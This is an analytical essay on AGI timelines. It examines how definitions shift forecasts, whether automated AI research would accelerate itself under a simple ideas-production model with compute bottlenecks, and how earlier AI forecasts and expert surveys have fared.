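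How much the definition matters depends on how quickly a forecaster expects AI to progress from one milestone to the next. Mowshowitz lists several events that people mean by "timelines", including a particular capability, an effect on the physical world, and the point where human decisions no longer change the outcome. He also expects an AI that can take over AI research (SAR) to lead quickly to one that dominates experts in every field (TED-AI). Choosing the wrong milestone shifts the date only a little for someone with that view, but it can shift the date by a generation for someone who expects slow change.

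### The claim that AGI has arrived

Some people think the forecast is already out of date. On September 3, 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, closed a press briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in a post that "AGI has arrived". According to 虎嗅网, he added in the same post that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to train Astra and that 400,000 more were on the way.

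AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman's qualifications that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. A year earlier, a panel would have had to examine the claim before OpenAI could stop sharing revenue. By September the claim had no effect on the contract, so nobody had to check it.

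A more serious argument that AGI is here predates Astra. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of the time were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but not very good. He thinks predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks.

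This is a reasonable use of the word "general", and probably closer to its original meaning than Brockman's. But an AGI of this kind has existed for several years without a singularity, so most forecasters were trying to date a different event.

Most critics of the September claims have a higher level of ability in mind. Goertzel found that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed Astra's use of symbolic models of the world, which he had recommended for years. But he did not accept success on ARC-AGI as proof of AGI, and he suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and agreed to count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

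Astra's published scores are uneven, so both sides can cite them. AGI Society lists 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, and only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Astra could qualify as general AI under a definition based on breadth or peak ability, but it cannot qualify under one that requires competence everywhere, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', until its weak areas improve.

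So the claim is true by the 2023 standard, unproven by Chollet's, and probably false by OpenAI's own. Agreeing on a label would not change what Astra can do or show whether it can speed up the research that leads to better models.

### How much the definitions explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI. Their study is a synthesis that language models largely drafted and the researchers revised and checked. It does not calculate how much of the disagreement definitions explain, but the available figures allow a rough comparison. Each row of the table changes one thing and keeps the others as similar as possible.

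| What changes | What stays the same | Difference in the date |
|---|---|---|
| "Every task" becomes "all occupations" | Survey and year | 69 years |
| Respondents give probabilities instead of years | Definition of HLMI and year | 17 years |
| The survey takes place in 2023 instead of 2022 | Definition of HLMI | 13 years |
| Hassabis's AGI replaces Legg's Minimal AGI | Company and year | Perhaps 1 to 2 years |
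| Lifland forecasts instead of Kokotajlo | Definition of the Automated Coder | 2 years and 2 months |

The largest difference is between two questions with almost the same meaning, so it reflects wording more than definition. In the third row, the definition of HLMI stayed the same, but the combined forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, apparently in response to new evidence.

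The definition of AGI affects the dates on forecasting platforms. Sarma and colleagues explain that a platform such as Metaculus has to define AGI in a way that someone can verify, which usually means a narrower and easier target. This probably makes its dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. In early 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was about 2033, fourteen years before the surveyed researchers' date for HLMI. Part of that gap must come from the definitions, but Metaculus users also had more than two extra years of evidence.

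The best evidence that experts disagree even when the definition is clear comes from a question that doesn't mention AGI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This target is far more precise than human-level intelligence, since the list of problems is public and mathematicians can check a proof. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81 percent, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. The following year, OpenAI's AI solved one of the problems, the Yang–Mills problem. The experts who gave 30 percent had understood the question but underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

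Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, for example, share a definition of the Automated Coder and a model for predicting it, yet their median dates in August were more than two years apart. They disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, and a better definition would not change that.

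## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

AI research would probably progress faster if AI did it instead of people. But for an intelligence explosion, each improvement would also have to make the next one come sooner. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could trigger such an explosion, and urged governments to act.

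### Chalmers's argument

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as a series of premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an ordinary person.
2. If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI of this last kind.

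Chalmers added the condition that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. By "soon afterwards" he meant within decades, which is far slower than the takeoffs many people now discuss.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and most of the dispute is over the third. Chalmers defends it with his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first new generation of AI is 10 percent more capable than the one before it. If the thesis holds, each later generation also gains 10 percent, and capability grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations there are.

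Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that Alan Turing's design ability seems only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also doubts that the example is about intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

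Both criticisms seem right. They leave the third premise with little support but don't show that it is false. To get further, we need a way to measure whether improvements in AI keep pace with the growing difficulty of making them.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard model of how research produces ideas, and several forecasters have adapted it to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let R be the amount of research. Then

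growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as much research brings twice the speed, and if λ is 0.5, it brings only about 1.4 times the speed. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. The forecast depends on the ratio

r = λ/β

which is the number of times software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research.

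As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, R depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling then provides more than enough extra research to offset the greater difficulty of the next. If r is below 1, each doubling provides too little, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

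| r | How long each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 40 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 1,023 years |

In the top row, the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on. However many there are, their total never exceeds 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Under these assumptions, Good's argument leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it leads to almost no speed-up if r is 0.5.

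*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that this is a model of a labor explosion, since A counts how many AI workers the chips can run, not how intelligent they are. The paper treats the model as something like a lower bound, because the AI workers could also work on making AI smarter.

### Estimates of r

AI has not yet done all the research in any field, so estimates of r come from research done by people. In an area of software, r is the number of times efficiency doubles while research effort doubles once. In 2024, Epoch AI found an r of about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

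In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion, relying heavily on Epoch's figures. Davidson and Houlden built a fuller model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that includes the initial speedup from automating research, the diminishing returns to running more AI researchers in parallel, and how far software is from its limits. Their central value for r is 1.2, and they consider values from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. If r is spread evenly across that range on a log scale, it has about a 58 percent chance of exceeding 1.

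Their forecast is less extreme than a curve that reaches infinity. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

These estimates start from the inside view that AI can supply its own research labor, but the number that determines whether this causes an explosion comes from the history of other software. Computer vision and chess engines are better comparisons for language models than farming is, but two or three fields are still a very small reference class, and the two values above fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

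### When experiments are the bottleneck

The simple model leaves out the computing power that companies need for experiments, and better software does not directly give them more chips. In the years Epoch studied, the number of researchers and their computing power both grew. If automation suddenly multiplies the researchers but not their computing power, the historical r is too high.

Suppose labor has a 40 percent share of research input and experiments have the other 60 percent:

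R = labor^0.4 × experimental compute^0.6

In the fast case, λ is 1, β is 0.5 and r is 2. If experimental compute stays fixed, doubling the software doubles the labor but multiplies R by only 2^0.4. The effective value of r is then 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, so progress no longer accelerates. Each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last, and ten doublings take about 14 years instead of 40 months.

The result is very sensitive to labor's share. Cotra's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic used a share of 50 percent, and Greenblatt's model uses 55 percent.

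| Labor's share | r needed for acceleration | An r of 2 becomes | An r of 1.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 55% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

An r of 2 leads to deceleration, steady growth or acceleration depending on which of these shares is right, and no one knows the share to within 15 percentage points. Epoch's figure of 1.4 for computer vision is below the threshold in every row.

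Fixed compute is an extreme assumption, though, because companies keep buying chips. If labor's share is 40 percent and experimental compute doubles every year, software that starts out doubling once a year would double about 3.7 times a year after five years, and would eventually approach six doublings a year. The pace levels off and depends on the supply of chips, so this is not an explosion. But six doublings is a 64-fold improvement each year, so progress could be fast even if r is below the threshold.

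The formula may also overstate the effect of adding AI labor, because it assumes that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. Under the formula, multiplying labor alone by 1,000 would multiply research input by about 16. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor and experiments can replace each other, at 1. If the elasticity is lower, there is a limit to how much extra labor can raise research input. At 0.5, even unlimited labor would raise it by only two-thirds.

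In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity from data on four AI companies. In their basic model it was about 2.6, which means that AI labor could largely replace experiments. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, it was close to zero, so AI labor could hardly replace experiments at all. The data were not enough to determine which model is right. That depends on how often a method that works in a small AI system also works in a large one, which AI companies can probably judge much better than outsiders can.

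FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the *AI 2027* forecasts, gives a more practical version of the objection. It expects that waiting weeks, months or years for real-world experiments would slow automated research considerably. It also thinks *AI 2027* may underestimate how much automated researchers would need to know about the organization they work in.

Automated researchers could make better use of limited computing power by choosing better experiments, stopping hopeless ones early and catching bugs before they waste a week of computing. Better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. These measures should help a good deal, but experiments that need a large model require more computing as the largest models grow. The shortage of computing power therefore seems more likely to limit the speedup than to prevent one.

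### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

Thorstad mainly objects that the singularity hypothesis assumes a growth rate without adequate support. He means a strong version of the hypothesis, in which AI becomes several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human level, and gives five reasons to doubt the rapid growth that is supposed to follow.

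People who are sceptical by default demand extraordinary evidence. But many current forecasters claim that AI will soon surpass experts in every field, which is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's and needs less evidence.

Thorstad's best evidence is that new ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. Each billion dollars of research led to more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

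However, the model already includes this effect as β, and the example of chips favors the other side. Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about every two years, or about 21 times. To keep up that pace, the industry had to increase its research eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore gave about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop a loop in which better chips did the research on chips, at least if the industry had needed only research.

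The American economy as a whole points the opposite way. Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors, whose study of chips Thorstad cites, found that ideas get harder to find much faster there than in chipmaking, and their figures imply an r of about a third. Past cases can therefore give an r of 5 or 0.3, depending on which one we choose, and that choice is another round of reference class tennis. Diminishing returns are nearly universal, but that doesn't tell us whether r is above 1.

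Thorstad argues that bottlenecks would limit how much AI research could speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the other tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He also points to physical limits, since the best chips now have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Both are strong arguments against infinite growth but weaker ones against growth that would transform the world. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, AI research that ran ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the pace never rose again.

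The remaining objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. In chess and Go, for example, enormous increases in computing power produced a steady rise in Elo ratings, the points system used to rank players. But Elo is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, and we can't determine from chess which of the two measures intelligence. Thorstad is right to ask what it would mean for a machine to be a thousand times as intelligent as a person, but his opponents can reasonably ask what it means to say that intelligence has grown only linearly.

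### Naam's estimate of the loop

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) makes a similar case from recent data on AI itself. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects extremely rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology, and says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

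Naam's estimate puts the strength of the present loop at 0.1 to 0.2, where a loop of strength 1 just sustains itself. On a simple reading, each gain in AI leads to a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large, which leads to a still smaller one, and so on. Together, these further gains add only 11 to 25 percent to the original improvement.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) sums up Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data indicate that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Faster progress will require exponentially more computing power and money. There was also no sign yet that AI progress had accelerated.

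Naam's last point now looks wrong for at least one company. He published his essay in September, and in November METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although how much AI contributed to the speedup is still disputed. But the speedup does not refute the rest of his case. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith also describes, accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

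We would expect rising costs whether r is above or below 1, since β is above zero in either case. The cost figures also come from a period when companies had to pay for nearly all additional research. In the intelligence-explosion scenario, much of it would be free, because with more efficient software the same chips could run more AI researchers. Experiments would not be free, so the cost figures are more worrying for them.

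There is a further problem with judging a fully automated loop by a partly automated one. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole process becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast:

- if AI does a quarter, 1.3 times
- if AI does nine-tenths, 10 times
- if AI does 99 percent, 100 times

This is the same arithmetic as Thorstad's bottleneck, and both sides can use it. Naam can point out that the hardest tenth of the work matters more than everything AI has automated so far. His opponents can reply that we should expect to see a weak loop until shortly before it becomes strong. Today's data are good evidence that self-improvement isn't yet sustaining itself, but much weaker evidence about what will happen when people no longer do any of the work.

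Naam also argues in a follow-up essay that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. In the model, this would mean a lower λ. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, a thousand times as many agents do only about 32 times as much, and an r of 2 falls to 1. In a passage that Smith quotes, Patel points out that AI already works at about ten times human speed. Extra speed helps more than extra agents because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work, though even a fast researcher has to wait for slow experiments.

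### How short each cycle can get

A company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help build the next one. A curve that reaches infinity in 41 months leaves out this delay by treating improvement as continuous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the delay the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

If every generation of AI takes at least, say, a month, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each makes a finite improvement, so AI's capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are. If the generation time falls toward zero fast enough, an unlimited number of generations fit into a finite period, and even small improvements can add up to infinity. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the simplest case, in which each generation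 takes half as long as the last.

If r is again 2 and each generation of models doubles the software level, but no generation can take less than three months, then the first five generations take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3. By month 40, when the continuous model is about to reach infinity, software has doubled seven times and is 128 times as efficient as at the start. After that it grows 16-fold a year. For about the first three years, anyone living through this would notice little difference from a singularity.

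Generation times vary enormously. Designing a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, while improving the way companies pretrain models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it within seconds, but doing so repeatedly without changing the model probably soon stops yielding improvements. The paper therefore predicts that progress will speed up while AI takes over from people, then settle at a fast exponential rate set by how quickly machines can complete a cycle, and finally level off as it nears some limit. That limit could be well below the highest intelligence physically possible if, for example, data on some skills are scarce.

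This argument from mechanism is persuasive against infinite growth. It's less reassuring about safety, as the paper says, because exponential growth at a high enough rate could still be too fast for companies and governments to follow. Growth that fast would count as a singularity by the definition most forecasters use.

### From superhuman research to superhuman everything

Even if automated research speeds itself up, it might produce AI that is extraordinarily good at AI research and not much else. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to lead fairly quickly to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Tadepalli thinks people who expect AGI late and people who expect it soon disagree most about this step. Those who expect it late usually argue that something outside AI research, such as the need to collect data in other fields, will delay TED-AI. METR's report isn't evidence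 for or against this argument, because it measured how fast Anthropic was improving at well-specified tasks.

Tadepalli finds it generally plausible that "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, would be a bottleneck, but admits that he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed notes that the AI industry used to pursue general intelligence but has in recent years concentrated on coding and AI research.

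How much automated AI research would speed itself up depends largely on whether a company can measure what it wants to improve. If a hospital needs an AI that comforts frightened patients, even a million automated researchers would need some way to tell which of two models does it better. They couldn't use a computer-checked proof to find out, and they would have to wait as long as human researchers do for patients to respond.

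In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to Cindy Wu's objection that defining good measures is most of the work of making AGI. He argues that general measures already exist. For instance, companies check during pretraining how well a model predicts text it has never seen. They could also measure how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

Patel adds that improvements in AI methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. Companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other kinds of work. He concedes that OpenAI's GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. But it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did,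 and he expects automated research to compress a similar amount of progress into one year.

He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The datasets had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do this without expertise in other fields, so an AI that replaced them could presumably do it too.

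These are good reasons to expect some transfer. The comparison with GPT-3 is weaker than it looks, because companies also used far more computing power to train GPT-6, and automated researchers can't produce chips at will. If algorithms provided half of the progress in the roughly six years between the two models, the arithmetic Cotra applied to Anthropic implies that they would have to improve about eleven times as fast to produce the same progress in one year. Automated research might achieve that speedup, but it is much more than METR has measured.

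The study of datasets also leaves a gap, because it concerns existing text. The skills in dispute are often ones that few people have written down, and a filter can't find examples of a skill that nobody has recorded.

Both sides support their proposed mechanisms with past cases that don't quite match the question. The transformer and reasoning models spread to new fields, but people judged the results each time. Tests like Epoch AI's, in which models preferred their own work to better work by people, suggest that AI still lacks this judgment. Broad transfer seems likely for work that leaves a digital record and has a usable measure of quality, which covers a large share of office jobs. For other work, a gap of several years between SAR and TED-AI would not be surprising.

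### What to measure

The most useful number would be r with experimental compute held fixed, but nobody outside the AI companies can estimate it well. A company could measure it by giving its AI researchers the same number of chips each quarter and recording how much more efficient they make its software. If the number of AI researchers doubles and progress per quarter keeps rising, λ is greater than β. If progress falls even as the AI researchers become better and more numerous, limited compute for experiments is probably slowing the research.

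Measurements of early progress would have to be very precise to show whether r is above or below 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The first two doublings then take about 23 months if r is 1.1 and 25 months if r is 0.9. We couldn't reliably detect that difference with any existing measure of AI progress. Yet ten doublings take less than 8 years at an r of 1.1 and more than 14 years at 0.9.

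*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion. The value of r could change as software improves, so a loop that looks self-sustaining one year might fade the next, or the reverse. Measurements of r are still evidence, but the paper recommends also looking at how r is changing and how far the generation time can fall. Companies can measure generation times directly, which they can't do with intelligence, and the paper suggests that governments might require companies to report them, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

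Popular measures of AI progress are poorly suited to detecting an intelligence explosion. METR's time horizon could in principle go to infinity without one, because an infinite horizon would only mean that a model could do the kinds of tasks in the test, of any length, with perfect reliability. The model could still be slow to learn, or poor at work the test does not cover.

Data on how well AI researchers can substitute for chips would also help. A company could cut the chips available to some of its teams, let them use as many AI researchers as they liked, and measure how much of the lost progress they recovered. Recovering nearly all of it would suggest that Whitfill and Wu's first model is right, and recovering hardly any would suggest that their second is.

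None of these would settle the step from SAR to TED-AI, which needs a test outside AI research. The natural test is to track how much models that companies have optimized for research and coding improve at work nobody trained them to do, such as negotiating, teaching or editing video. If those skills improve almost as fast as research skills, that would support Patel's expectation of general improvement. If the gap keeps widening, Tadepalli's fuzzy-task bottleneck becomes more plausible, even if AI research keeps getting faster.

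## Whose forecasts have come true

No measurements yet show whether automated research speeds itself up, so people often judge a forecast by the forecaster's record. This is an outside view of the forecasters, with their earlier predictions as the reference class. Many older forecasts set dates for human-level AI that passed without it. Since 2022, though, AI has reached most forecast milestones sooner than people expected.

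### Human-level AI in about twenty years

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Only 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The others described scenarios or plans, or argued that AI was impossible.

To make the 95 forecasts comparable, Armstrong turned each into a single year. He used the year itself if someone gave it a 50 percent chance, and the midpoint if someone gave a range. A phrase like "within thirty years" could mean a range or a deadline, so he decided which from the surrounding text.

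The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 had clustered at about the same distance. A cynical explanation is that a date twenty years away is close enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will expose the mistake during the predictor's career. Still, a third of the predictions falling in one ten-year window is only weak evidence of a shared habit.

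Armstrong and Sotala tested another explanation, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. If the law were true, most of the predicted dates would fall close to the predictor's expected death, but only 12 of them, or 22 percent, came within five years of it.

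The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, was based on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, lead author of the AI Impacts surveys, reported the error in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had misread a column about how each person argued for a date as a column about who was an expert. The total of 34 out of 95 does not depend on that column.

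Their theoretical reason for distrusting experts is better. People become good at judgments they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on. A chess player finds out within hours whether a plan was sound, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years makes that judgment once and may wait twenty years to learn whether it was right.

Armstrong and Sotala thought sudden insights, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, were especially hard to predict. In 2012 the hypothesis had been open for 153 years, which they took as a hint that nobody was about to prove it. It was proved 14 years later with help from AI. Laplace's rule, with one trial a year, would have given about an 8 percent chance of a proof within that time.

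### Dreyfus and the Dartmouth founders

The people who founded AI research were among the worst early forecasters. The organizers of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College thought ten scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Herbert Simon, who took part, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, one of the organizers, expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

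Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who argued that skill doesn't come from following rules, did much better, though he had never built an AI system. In a 1965 report for RAND, he argued that the field's early progress in translation, games and problem solving was already stalling, and that more work of the same kind would not lead to general intelligence. This described the next few decades fairly well. He did worse on chess, where he had made fun of how badly computers played and then lost a game to one in 1967.

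Both sides took an inside view, so we can't learn much from the episode about whether inside or outside views forecast better. It does show that someone outside the field can take a better inside view than the experts. Simon and Minsky knew far more about the programs than Dreyfus did, but they assumed that the remaining problems would resemble the ones they had solved, while Dreyfus asked what the programs lacked. His success is only weak evidence that today's sceptics are right, because he was arguing against rule-based programs.

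### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveying many less famous researchers avoids depending on a few famous people. AI Impacts did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying researchers who had published at leading conferences. The 2022 survey had about 700 respondents from two venues, and the 2023 survey, which produced the 2047 date for HLMI, had about four times as many. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15 percent of the people it invited took part. That is a good response rate for a survey of this kind, but the other 85 percent may think differently.

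Each respondent gives three points for a milestone, such as the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. Suppose three researchers see an even chance of a milestone by 2035, 2045 and 2150. The median is 2045, but the mean is 2077, and an analyst could report either as the group's forecast.

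Wording matters even more, since asking about the full automation of labor instead of HLMI gave a date 69 years later. Comparisons between waves are safer because the questions stayed mostly the same. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

It is reasonable for forecasters to change their forecasts a lot after surprising news, but they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they can, they should make that revision now. Sarma and colleagues report that expert forecasts have moved from mid-century toward the near term over about five years. Repeated changes in one direction suggest that forecasters were slow to react to evidence, although a series of real surprises would produce the same pattern.

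Some of the survey's shorter-range forecasts can also be checked now. In 2016, respondents expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022.

### The 2022 tournament and LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts and superforecasters more systematically in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 169 forecasters from the two groups went through four stages of discussion over four months. The organizers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether forecasters who were accurate in the short run held different views of the long run.

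The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. They also had to explain their answers, so others can examine why a forecast failed.

LEAP surveys a much broader group of experts than AI Impacts does. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. LEAP also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

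*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the latest long-range forecasts, made in April and May 2026. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

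The condition is easy to overlook. With a one-in-five chance of no AGI before 2100, the year with an even chance overall is when the conditional probability reaches

0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 percent

The experts gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, which puts the 62.5 percent point at about 2057. This is approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, but quoting 2050 as the panel's date for AGI still overstates its confidence by several years.

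The institute at first misreported another LEAP result, announcing that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected this after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected. The survey had asked panelists to estimate what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. A panelist certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

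### A gold medal and a Millennium Prize

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
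| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four resulted from better language models. If the institute in effect measured one surprise four times, the ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 3, which is a modest advantage for the experts.

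The gap in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields also largely disappeared when the institute scored all the resolved questions, including those on energy, weapons and carbon capture. Members of the public did much worse than either group.

The forecasts for harder mathematics were further off. The newest AI Impacts survey, described in Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), asked over 1,000 researchers in December 2024 when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median date.

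Other forecasts of the same kind of event were somewhat better. In the late summer of 2025, LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, at 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Todd, a member of the panel who expected faster progress than most, gave 7 percent by the end of 2027. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was still December 2035 in June 2026. But only 17 people had answered, and the question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which can take years after a proof is complete.

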